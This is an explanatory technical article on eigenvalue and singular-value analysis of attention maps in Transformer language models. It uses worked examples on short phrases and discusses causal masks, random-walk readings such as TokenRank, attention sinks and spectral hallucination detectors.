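# Eigenvalue analysis of attention in Transformer language models: what it shows about words, phrases and longer text

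## Attention, eigenvalues and the matrices that get decomposed

The Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and moves information between them through an operation called attention. For every text, attention produces square matrices, which are tables of numbers that record how strongly each token draws on each other token. Researchers can study these matrices with eigenvalue analysis, a tool from linear algebra that splits a matrix into separate components and gives each one a number for its strength. Applied to attention, it might show which words a model treats as belonging together, how those words form phrases and sentences, and how the grouping changes from one layer to the next.

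No single method goes by the name "eigenvalue analysis of attention". Researchers decompose at least six different matrices, and the results answer different questions.

### From a text to an attention map

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), the list has 768 entries. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The matrices that get decomposed all come from the attention part.

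That part consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own weights. A head multiplies the vector xᵢ of token i by three weight matrices and obtains three shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 entries: a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. Queries and keys settle how much one token draws on another. Values carry the content that then moves. For token i and token j the attention score is

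sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product is large and positive when long vectors point the same way. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, gives the reason for the square root. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. With d = 64 a typical score would then be about 8 in size, and the next step would put almost all the weight on a single token. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

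The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores of token i into positive weights that sum to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

In the text "the cat sleeps", with one token per word, "sleeps" might have a score of 0 with "the", 2 with "cat" and 1 with itself. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives attention weights of 0.09 for "the", 0.67 for "cat" and 0.24 for "sleeps" itself. These weights form the row for "sleeps" in the attention map A.

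GPT-style models add a causal mask: a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. "The" can then attend only to itself. If "cat" has a score of 0 with "the" and 1 with itself, the whole map is:

| Attending token | "the" | "cat" | "sleeps" |
|---|---|---|---|
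| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "sleeps" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Every entry above the diagonal is zero, so the map is lower triangular. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and many of the studies use, has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

Finally, the head sums the values, weighted by the map, and multiplies the result by a fourth weight matrix, W_O, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream. The head's output for token i is W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Elhage and colleagues rewrite the head's computation in an equivalent form with two weight matrices. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, produces the scores, since sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what a token contributes when another token attends to it, since the output is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ. Where a head moves information from can therefore be separated from what information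 it moves. Working models don't multiply these matrices out, because that would be very slow, but the equivalent form makes the head easier to study.

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A text of 128 tokens therefore produces 144 attention maps with 16,384 entries each, or about 2.4 million numbers in total.

### Eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M lengthens, shortens or flips without otherwise changing its direction, so that Mv = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue.

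Consider the matrix M with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). It could be the attention map of an unmasked head on a text of two tokens, each of which puts 0.7 of its attention on itself and 0.3 on the other. M is symmetric, so swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying M by (1, −1) gives (0.4, −0.4), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.4. Solving det(M − λI) = 0, where I is the identity matrix, gives both eigenvalues without having to guess the eigenvectors. For this matrix, the equation is (0.7 − λ)² − 0.3² = 0.

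The vector (1, 1) stands for whatever the two tokens have in common and (1, −1) for the difference between them. One pass through the head leaves the common part alone and cuts the difference to 40% of its size. Five passes would cut it to about 1%. Neither component disturbs the other, and the matrix is exactly their sum:

M = 1 · uuᵀ + 0.4 · wwᵀ

with u and w the two eigenvectors, scaled to length 1.

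Every symmetric matrix of real numbers can be written as a sum of terms, each built from one eigenvector and weighted by its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are real, and the eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to one another, with as many eigenvectors as the matrix has rows. Dropping the terms whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value leaves the closest approximation, in squared error, possible with the remaining number of terms. For a longer text, each eigenvector has one entry per token, and a set of tokens with large entries of the same sign is a candidate for a group. This is why researchers are interested in using eigenvectors to find phrases.

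### What goes wrong without symmetry

An attention map is rarely symmetric. In the example, "sleeps" attends to "cat", but the mask prevents "cat" from attending to "sleeps". Without symmetry, three of the guarantees no longer hold.

Eigenvalues can be complex numbers. Suppose an unmasked head has three tokens, and the first attends entirely to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The attention matrix then shifts the tokens' contents around a cycle, and its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. The complex pair describes the rotation, but ranking the eigenvalues by strength requires a further convention, such as taking absolute values, which are all 1 here.

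Eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. For example, a masked head on two tokens might have the map with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 0.5, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The vector (1, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 1), but writing it in terms of the eigenvectors requires both in equal measure, since (1, 0) = (1, 1) − (0, 1). Elhage and colleagues warn that the correct expansion uses the inverse of the matrix of eigenvectors, which can behave quite differently from a projection onto them.

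A matrix may also have too few eigenvectors to rebuild it. Suppose the first of three tokens attends only to itself, and each of the other two splits its attention evenly between itself and the token before it. The rows of the attention matrix are then (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The eigenvalue 0.5 occurs twice but has only one independent eigenvector, (0, 0, 1). Together with the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1, that makes two, and decomposing the matrix into a sum of components requires three. Trained models rarely produce such a matrix exactly, but a matrix close to one has nearly parallel eigenvectors, and the computed results are unstable.

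### Singular values

Every matrix, symmetric or not, square or not, has a singular value decomposition. It gives the matrix as a sum

M = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the singular values σ are real and never negative, the input directions v are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions u. Each input direction goes to its partner: M vₖ = σₖ uₖ. For an attention map, vₖ assigns a number to each token as something to attend to, and uₖ assigns a number to each token as one that attends. The price is that a component now consists of two vectors where an eigenvector was one.

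The squares of M's singular values are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix MMᵀ. *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* uses this identity to classify attention heads by their query-key weights. If M is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Otherwise the two can differ, as in the masked two-token map above, which has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 but singular values of about 1.14 and 0.44.

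The choice between eigenvalues and singular values depends on the use. Embree (2017) points out in *Singular Value Decomposition* that eigenvalues suit a matrix that is applied repeatedly to its own output, but are often less illuminating in general data problems. A head applies its map only once per text, which favours singular values. Eigenvalues are more useful when the sign matters, because a negative eigenvalue indicates a reversal, while singular values are never negative.

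A matrix and its transpose, which swaps the rows and columns, have the same eigenvalues and the same singular values. Neither list of numbers therefore records the direction of attention, which matters for language. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves a related result for a rescaled attention map: a measure that depends only on the singular values, or only on the symmetric part, cannot detect the direction in which information flows. The singular vectors can still preserve the direction, because transposing the matrix swaps the u's and the v's.

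### Six matrices under one name

Neither "attention matrix" nor "attention scores" has a fixed meaning. *Eigen Analysis of Self-Attention and its Reconstruction from Partial Computation* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) uses the letter A for the scores before the softmax. *Decoding Self-Attention* (Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre, 2026) uses "attention scores" for the weights that the attention layer returns. The table distinguishes the main possible meanings, with n as the number of tokens in the text and m as the length of the residual stream vector, which is 768 in small GPT-2.

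| Matrix | Size | Depends on the text? | Symmetric? | Question its decomposition can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores, before the softmax | n × n | Yes | Not in general | How many separate query-key patterns does the head use on this text? |
| Attention map A | n × n | Yes | Rarely; lower triangular under a causal mask | What would repeated mixing by this head do to the tokens' content? |
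| Symmetrised attention W = ½(A + Aᵀ) and its Laplacian L = D − W | n × n | Yes | Yes | Which tokens form groups with strong links inside and weak links outside? |
| Covariance of scores over many texts | n² × n² | On the collection, not on any one text | Yes | Which whole patterns of attention recur from text to text? |
| QK matrix | m × m | No | Not in general | Which features of an attending token match which features of an attended one? |
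| OV matrix | m × m | No | Not in general | Which features does the head pass on, and which does it reverse? |

The softmax that turns the score matrix into the attention map changes the eigenvalues, so a result about one matrix does not carry over to the other. Suppose that every score in a masked head is zero. The eigenvalues of the score matrix are then all zero, but the softmax makes each token spread its attention evenly over itself and its predecessors. On four tokens, the resulting map has eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. Adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the map unchanged, since the softmax depends only on differences within a row, but it generally changes the eigenvalues of the score matrix.

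Symmetrising the matrix restores real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, but it discards the direction of attention. In "the cat sleeps", the weight of 0.67 from "sleeps" to "cat" and the weight of 0 from "cat" to "sleeps" are averaged into one link of about 0.33. The text can then be treated as a network, or graph, whose points are tokens. Its graph Laplacian is D − W, where W is the matrix of link strengths and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the total strength of each token's links.

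To compute the covariance, Bhojanapalli and colleagues flatten each 128 × 128 score matrix into a list of 16,384 numbers, multiply every entry by every other, and average the products over heads, layers and a large collection of texts. They do not subtract the mean first, so the result is a covariance only in a loose sense. An eigenvector of the covariance matrix has 16,384 entries, and folding it back into a square gives a complete pattern of attention. They stress that the number of important components is a different quantity from the rank of any one score matrix.

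The QK and OV matrices consist of trained weights and are the same for every text. They describe how a head tends to behave in general, so analysing a particular sentence also requires that sentence's vectors. Both matrices are large but low-rank. Because they pass through the narrow query or value vectors, each has at most 64 nonzero singular values in a head of width 64. Eigenvalues mean different things in the two matrices. In the QK matrix, if two token vectors both lie along an eigenvector, a positive eigenvalue raises the score between them and a negative one lowers it. The QK matrix need not be symmetric, but it can behave symmetrically. *The self hating attention head* analyses a head in small GPT-2 that links "cat" to "dog" but suppresses attention from a token to itself, and attributes this pattern to a symmetric form with negative eigenvalues.

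### The proposal

A heatmap shows one attention map at a time, as a grid of word pairs. Eigenvalue analysis is meant to replace hundreds of these grids with a few components. Because each component has an entry for every token, it could also reveal a whole phrase or clause. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues expressed a similar hope for weights, where the OV matrix of a single head has some 2.5 billion entries when written out over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They were optimistic that the right decomposition "could be highly informative", but did not yet have a clear answer as to which one to use.

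There is good evidence that attention can be compressed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that 200 of the 16,384 possible components hold over 90% of the total strength of BERT's attention scores on Wikipedia text. This result does not establish whether any of the 200 corresponds to a linguistic unit.

Vanni and colleagues say that BertViz, a popular tool that draws attention as lines between words, shows too many links to rank or interpret. They instead trained very small GPT-style models, with nearly 6 million parameters and two heads, separately on speeches by Emmanuel Macron, on Cicero and on Shakespeare's plays. For each pair of words, they summed the attention in both directions over the whole training corpus. They then used correspondence analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to reduce the table for the 300 most frequent words to two axes. Words of the same grammatical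 class appeared near one another. In the French corpus, one axis separated pronouns and auxiliary verbs from the nouns that name political topics. In the Latin corpus, the words in fixed expressions such as "populus Romanus" appeared close together.

In the same study, the summed attention correlated at more than 0.80 with simple counts of how often two words occur near each other, across all three corpora and every window size tested. For Latin with a two-word window, the correlation was 0.97. Much of the grouping could therefore have been found without a neural network. The study also grouped the words of a vocabulary, using tiny models that see 20 words at a time, so it is weak evidence about how a large model groups the words of one particular sentence.

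There is no standard procedure, so anyone trying the idea on a larger model must also choose one. Even the graph methods, which share the formula L = D − W, differ in their details. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) symmetrises each head and combines the heads with adjustable weights that sum to 1. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) weights each head by its total attention. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) does the same, and notes that all heads have the same total in standard attention, because each of the n rows sums to 1. The weighting is then a plain average. The paper also tests a normalised Laplacian, which rescales every link by the totals of the two tokens it joins.

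Other choices change the input more drastically. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) deletes special tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of a text, and rescales each row to sum to 1 again. The first token is often an attention sink, which receives much attention whatever it means, so including it can change the graph a lot. Deleting "the" from the example would raise the weight that "sleeps" gives "cat" from 0.67 to 0.73. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses attention to sort data points into clusters, corrects the uneven rows caused by the causal mask before it symmetrises the matrix and looks for groups. Because of the mask, the second point in a list has almost nothing to attend to except the first, so it always gives the first very high attention, whether or not the two are similar.

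## What the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one attention map say

The most direct approach is to compute the eigenvalues of the attention map A that one head produces for one text, without symmetrising A or otherwise preparing it. Three facts limit the information these eigenvalues can contain, whatever the text is about.

The softmax makes each row of A sum to 1. Multiplying A by the vector (1, 1, …, 1) adds up each row and gives the same vector back, so this vector is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. No eigenvalue can exceed 1 in absolute value, because each row of A takes a weighted average, which can't be larger in absolute value than the largest number averaged. Researchers usually look first at the component of a matrix with the largest eigenvalue. In an attention map, that eigenvalue is 1 for every text, and its eigenvector gives every token the same number.

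Renumbering the tokens also leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Let P be the matrix that shuffles the entries of a vector into the new order. The renumbered map is PAPᵀ, and if Av = λv, then

(PAPᵀ)(Pv) = PAv = λPv

because PᵀP = I. The eigenvalue λ survives, and its eigenvector has the same entries in the new order. Only the bookkeeping changes here: a model that received the words themselves in a different order would produce a different map. A list of eigenvalues therefore holds no record of which token is which. Any link from an eigenvalue to a word has to go through an eigenvector.

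The third fact concerns GPT-style models, where the causal mask makes A lower triangular. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the equation det(A − λI) = 0 becomes

(A₁₁ − λ)(A₂₂ − λ) … (Aₙₙ − λ) = 0

and its solutions are A₁₁, A₂₂ and so on down the diagonal. The entry Aᵢᵢ is the attention that token i pays to itself. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out this property for the attention maps of large language models. The eigenvalues of a masked head are thus a list of self-attention weights. They contain nothing about any pair of words, and finding them takes no eigenvalue software. BERT has no causal mask, so this third fact does not apply to it.

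### A four-token example

Suppose that a masked head processes "the old man slept", with one token per word, and produces this map:

| Attending token | "the" | "old" | "man" | "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "old" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "man" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "slept" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The eigenvalues are 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. In this map "man" gives half its attention to "old", which looks like a link between a noun and its adjective. Changing the third row to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0) makes "man" attend mainly to "the", but the eigenvalues stay the same, even though anyone looking for phrases would describe the two maps differently. Any other rearrangement of attention below the diagonal also leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. For a text of 128 tokens, the map has 8,128 entries below the diagonal, and these contain every relation between two different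 words.

The eigenvectors do change. Solving the four rows of Ax = 0.4x from the top down gives the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.4. The first row requires x₁ = 0.4x₁, so x₁ is 0. The second row holds for any x₂, so x₂ can be 1. The third row is then 0.5 + 0.3x₃ = 0.4x₃, which gives x₃ = 5, and the fourth gives x₄ = 15.5. With the changed row, the third equation becomes 0.2 + 0.3x₃ = 0.4x₃, and x₃ falls to 2.

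| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector, original map | Eigenvector, changed map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 0.4 | (0, 1, 5, 15.5) | (0, 1, 2, 6.5) |
| 0.3 | (0, 0, 1, 6) | (0, 0, 1, 6) |
| 0.2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

So the eigenvectors contain the information about word pairs, but they are hard to read as groups of words. The eigenvalue 0.4 is the self-attention of "old", yet the largest entry in its eigenvector belongs to "slept". This shape is largely due to the mask, which forces a zero for every token before the one whose self-attention is the eigenvalue. The entries after that token often grow. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens ignores the words completely, yet the eigenvector for its second eigenvalue is (0, 1, 2, 3).

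The eigenvectors are also unstable. The 5 in the original eigenvector comes from dividing 0.5 by the difference between two self-attention weights, 0.4 and 0.3. If the self-attention weight of "old" were 0.31 instead of 0.4, the same entry would be 50, even though nothing about "man" had changed. The last three eigenvectors of the original map also lie within about 18 degrees of one another, so their contributions are hard to separate reliably.

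### The log-determinant

The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues. For a masked attention map, the logarithm of the determinant is therefore the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal:

log det A = log A₁₁ + log A₂₂ + … + log Aₙₙ

In the example, this is 0 − 0.92 − 1.20 − 1.61 = −3.73, both before and after the change to the third row.

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues used this quantity in *LLM-Check* (2024) to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. They divide it by the number of tokens and call the result the attention score. They present the method as eigenvalue analysis and also note that the maps are lower triangular. The score is fast to compute because it needs only one pass through the model and one number per token from each map.

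Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, informally describe the attention score as a measure of how much each token attends to itself. They tested it by giving Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct ready-made answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, with controlled flaws added to the bad answers. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the three subjects combined and the best layer chosen for each task, the attention score's AUROC was 0.96 for answers to the wrong question but only 0.60 for the most severe numerical errors. For incoherent answers, which repeated the response several times with different numbers, it was 0.08, far worse than guessing.

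This pattern is consistent with a measure of how much each token attends to itself. A correct answer in the test repeats the question word for word, so its tokens can attend to the earlier copy. Tokens in an answer to a different question may attend more to themselves because they lack that copy, while a repetitive answer contains extra copies that may draw attention away from the tokens themselves.

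Length is another possible explanation, because a token late in a long text has more tokens to divide its attention among. For a head that spreads its attention evenly, the score is −1.51 on 10 tokens and −3.64 on 100, even though it is already an average per token. Repetition lengthens an answer and lowers the score, while cutting an answer short, another of the corruptions, raises it. The AUROC for the shortened answers was 0.83. Dahlem and colleagues found that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of their spectral measures by up to 0.28.

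Reports differ even on whether hallucinations raise or lower the score. Yeats and colleagues associate hallucinations with higher attention scores, while Binkowski and colleagues say that *LLM-Check* found lower scores for hallucinated text. If repetition and length drive the score, the direction of the effect could well vary between datasets.

Binkowski and colleagues also compared trained detectors across 28 combinations of four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and seven sets of questions. One detector used the largest eigenvalues of each attention map, and another used each map's log-determinant. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) had introduced the eigenvalue detector as a baseline alongside its main method, which uses Laplacian eigenvalues. AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 for the eigenvalue detector and from 0.72 to 0.86 for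 the log-determinant detector. The two differed by no more than about 0.02 in 27 of the 28 combinations, as expected, since both summarize the same diagonal. Self-attention weights clearly carry some signal about whether an answer is sound, but grammar and phrase structure aren't needed to explain it.

### Eigenvectors, symmetrising and singular values

There are three ways to bring the lost word pairs back into the analysis. One is to keep the eigenvectors of A along with the eigenvalues. If A has enough independent eigenvectors, we can rebuild the whole map from the two together. The drawbacks are the lopsided shape and the instability described above.

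The other two replace the matrix. Symmetrising gives W = ½(A + Aᵀ), and the singular value decomposition works on A directly. Both react to the change in the row for "man":

| Computed from the map | Original row for "man" | Changed row for "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of A | 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Eigenvalues of W | 1.19, 0.58, 0.23, −0.09 | 1.23, 0.47, 0.28, −0.07 |
| Singular values of A | 1.25, 0.75, 0.46, 0.06 | 1.32, 0.67, 0.34, 0.08 |

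The eigenvectors of W are perpendicular, but W does not preserve the direction of attention. Dahlem and colleagues propose a coefficient that measures the size of the asymmetry, but it is the same for a map and its transpose, so it cannot be used to recover the direction.

Averaging loses less information when the map is masked, however. Tokens never attend to later ones, so we can recover A from W and the token order by doubling the entries below the diagonal and setting those above it to zero. In BERT, attention runs both ways, so averaging combines two different weights that we can't recover from W.

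Symmetrising also means that the rows of W no longer sum to 1, so the leading eigenvector is no longer constant and gives more weight to tokens that receive a lot of attention. In the original example it is about (1, 0.49, 0.31, 0.17), which ranks the four words by position. The leading eigenvector is now informative in principle, but here it mostly reflects the mask.

The singular value decomposition avoids the averaging but needs two vectors per component. The singular values alone still cannot be used to identify a word, because renumbering the tokens does not change them either. The diagonal also determines their product, which is 0.024 in both columns of the table, the same as the product of the eigenvalues.

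### The map as a random walk

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) gives the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of an attention map a more concrete meaning by treating the map as a Markov chain. The weights in each row are positive or zero and sum to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. A walker standing on a token moves to another token, or stays put, with the probabilities in that token's row. This process is a Markov chain because the next move depends only on the current position.

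One step from "slept" gives its row of A, (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2). Multiplying that row by A gives the probabilities after two steps, (0.30, 0.36, 0.30, 0.04). "Slept" gives "old" a weight of only 0.1, but it also attends to "man", which attends to "old", so the walker reaches "old" on the second step with probability 0.36. With the changed third row, this probability is only 0.18. The two-step walk therefore distinguishes the two maps, which the eigenvalues could not do, and it links the verb to the adjective through the noun. Erel and colleagues call this multi-bounce attention. They acknowledge that the attention operation models only direct relationships. Multiplying the maps of successive layers is a different technique, called attention rollout.

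Under suitable conditions, the walker's position settles down after many steps, whatever the starting token. The long-run probabilities form the stationary vector π, which satisfies

πA = π

This makes π a left eigenvector of A, meaning one that multiplies A from the left, with eigenvalue 1. Unlike the right eigenvector for that eigenvalue, whose entries are all equal in every map, π depends on the text. A token scores highly in π if it receives attention from other tokens that score highly. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in the same way, with links in place of attention.

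The second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, λ₂, measures how slowly the walk settles. The remaining distance from π is multiplied by roughly |λ₂| at each step. For example, in a head without a mask, each token of "red wine white bread" might give 0.45 to itself, 0.45 to its partner in the phrase, and 0.05 to each of the other two. Then λ₂ is 0.8, and its eigenvector, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates "red wine" from "white bread". The walker crosses from one phrase to the other only once in ten steps on average. Groups that the walker rarely leaves are called metastable. If every token gave 0.25 to each of the four tokens, including itself, λ₂ would be 0. In one head of an image model, Erel and colleagues measured a λ₂ of 0.44 for a real picture and 0.16 for random pixels.

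Some maps have more than one stationary vector, for instance if the tokens fall into two groups that never attend to each other. To guarantee a unique one, Erel and colleagues borrow a correction from PageRank:

A′ = αA + (1 − α)/n

At each step, the walker follows the attention weights with probability α and otherwise jumps to one of the n tokens, each equally likely. TokenRank is the stationary vector of A′. The jumps also make the walk converge faster, because they multiply every eigenvalue except the first by α.

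### Experiments with TokenRank

Erel and colleagues tested these ideas on image models, in which the tokens are mostly patches of a picture. Four of their results compare multi-step methods with a single step:

| Task | Measure | Several steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline a named object in 4,276 pictures | Mean average precision | 94.29 (two steps) | 87.20 (one column of the map) |
| Classify pictures from their importance maps, with the image model DINOv2 | Accuracy, % | 93.27 (TokenRank) | 91.34 (column sums) |
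| Hide the top-ranked tokens from DINOv2 | Remaining accuracy, as an area under a curve; lower is better | 0.64 (TokenRank) | 0.71 (column sums) |
| Guide an image generator | Inception Score, a measure of quality and variety | 18.37 (TokenRank) | 17.69 (column sums) |

The improvements are consistent but mostly modest. In the outlining task, the previous best method had a lower mean average precision, 90.45, but slightly better overlap between the predicted and true outlines, at 71.04 against 70.20. A third step in the same direction lowered the mean average precision from 94.29 to 89.80, which Erel and colleagues attribute to the walk drifting towards the background of the picture. With the image generator, TokenRank reduced the distance between generated and real images from 52.48 to 50.14, but the generator did better without any guidance, at 45.77.

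The outlining method also weighted each head by its λ₂, on the theory that a slower walk has more structure. Removing those weights lowered the mean average precision only from 94.29 to 94.28, so nearly all of the gain came from the second step. Weighting also had little effect when a classifier was trained on averages of the heads. Accuracy rose from 71.62% to 72.36% for DINOv2 and did not change for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

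None of these experiments analyses text. Words appear only as prompts and category names for image models. Erel and colleagues mention natural language as a possible further use.

The closest evidence for text is older and comes from a different kind of network. *Text Information Aggregation with Centrality Attention* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2020) combines the vectors of all the words in a text into one. It uses a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and a small additional network trained to score the connection between every pair of words. The leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix gives each word its weight. All entries of the matrix are positive, which guarantees exactly one such eigenvector with only positive entries. Replacing ordinary self-attention weights with these raised accuracy on all five classification tasks, from 43.3% to 48.2% on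 film reviews and from 86.4% to 88.5% on a simpler task with single sentences. This supports the idea that a word's importance depends on the importance of the words connected to it. But the matrix was trained for that purpose, so the result does not show that a Transformer's existing attention maps contain the same information.

### What the causal mask does to the walk

In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the attention map is (1, 0, …, 0). A walker that reaches this token never leaves, so it is an absorbing state. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so every other token gives some attention to the first one, and the walker eventually reaches it. Starting from "slept", the probability of being on "the" is 0.10 after one step, 0.30 after two, 0.58 after three and more than 0.998 after ten. The stationary vector is (1, 0,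 0, 0), and it would have the same form for any other text or masked head.

Random jumps prevent this collapse. With α = 0.85, the usual value for PageRank, the TokenRank of "the old man slept" is about (0.76, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05). The change to the row for "man" shifts it to (0.79, 0.08, 0.08, 0.05), so TokenRank does respond to the attention weights. But the head that ignores the words and spreads attention evenly over the visible tokens gives (0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.05), almost the same as the original example. Most of the ranking therefore comes from the mask and the position of each token.

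Deleting the first token, as some graph methods do with special tokens, does not solve the problem either. Removing "the" and rescaling the remaining rows to sum to 1 leaves "old" able to attend only to itself, so it becomes the new absorbing state.

A mask also changes the meaning of the second eigenvalue, which becomes the largest self-attention weight of any token after the first. Weighting heads by λ₂ would then favour any head in which one later token attends mostly to itself, whether or not the other tokens form groups. In the example with two phrases, applying a mask and rescaling the rows gives a λ₂ of 0.82. This is the self-attention weight of "white", which can otherwise attend only to the unrelated "red wine". The corresponding eigenvector, about (0, 0, 1, 1.22), happens to separate the two phrases, so eigenvectors of masked maps can help with grouping. It separates them because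 the phrases are adjacent and the second begins with "white", as the zeros can only separate the beginning of a text from the rest.

In masked models, it is more useful to count the walk's visits to each token before absorption. *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024), a study of hallucinations in language models, adds an absorbing state to the tokens of a text and computes the expected number of visits to each token before the walk reaches that state. If Q contains the probabilities of moving between the non-absorbing tokens, the expected visits are the entries of (I − Q)⁻¹. The same calculation works for "the old man slept" with "the" as the absorbing state. A walk that starts at "slept" visits "old" 1.10 times on average in the original map and 0.57 times in the changed one. The averages for "slept" and "man" stay at 1.25 and 1.07. The eigenvalues are the same for both maps, but the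 expected visits differ for "old", the word whose link was weakened.

### Attention sinks

The absorbing first token resembles the attention sinks of trained models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) defines a sink as a token whose average incoming attention, computed from its column of the map, is much larger than is typical for the text. The paper traces sinks to the softmax, which makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

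The first token is a convenient place for an attention sink because all later tokens can see it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token never takes in information from other tokens through attention, which gives it a uniquely stable role. The paper suggests that sinks might help by slowing over-smoothing, the tendency of token vectors to become more alike, and cites findings that forcibly removing sinks makes models perform worse. The argument from visibility doesn't apply to models with two-way attention, so *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the existence of sinks in such models as an open question.

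An absorbing state is not the same as a sink. The mask makes the first token absorbing in every head. Even if each later token gave it only 1% of its attention, the walk would still end there, but it would take longer. Sinks result from training and vary from head to head. To find one, it is better to look at incoming attention after a single step than at the stationary vector. Binkowski and colleagues average each token's column over the tokens that can attend to it. In the example, this gives 0.48 for "the", 0.33 for "old", 0.45 for "man" and 0.20 for "slept". "Man" scores close to "the" because "slept" attends to it so strongly, whereas TokenRank put the two far apart.

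For maps without a mask, *ASAP* (2026) describes a sink as a relaxed version of an absorbing state, meaning a token that receives more than an equal share of attention from every token. According to the paper, such a token should gather more of the walk's probability with each layer, but the condition alone guarantees only that its share stays above average. If each of four tokens gives the sink exactly 0.4 of its attention, the sink's share is 0.4 after one step and stays there.

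Depth can strengthen the pull towards the start of a text. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that as tokens pass through more masked layers, each with its own map, the share contributed by the original first token approaches 100% and the shares of all the others shrink exponentially. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this down but does not prevent it. If all tokens can attend to a fixed group of opening tokens, the group's combined share approaches 100%. The proof relies on the softmax giving every permitted link a weight above zero, and Wu and colleagues note that replacing it with a function that can give zero weight makes sinks weaker in practice. Their equations leave out the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. The theorem therefore describes a tendency of masked attention, and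 real models need not come near the limit.

Incoming attention is also more useful than the eigenvalues for detecting hallucinations. Binkowski and colleagues trained a detector on the largest column averages of each head, and it outperformed the one trained on eigenvalues in 27 of their 28 combinations. Column averages include attention between different tokens, which the eigenvalues of a masked map leave out. The top-ranked sink was almost always in the prompt and was usually the beginning-of-text marker. Lower-ranked sinks appeared more often in the generated answer, and adding a few of them improved detection noticeably.

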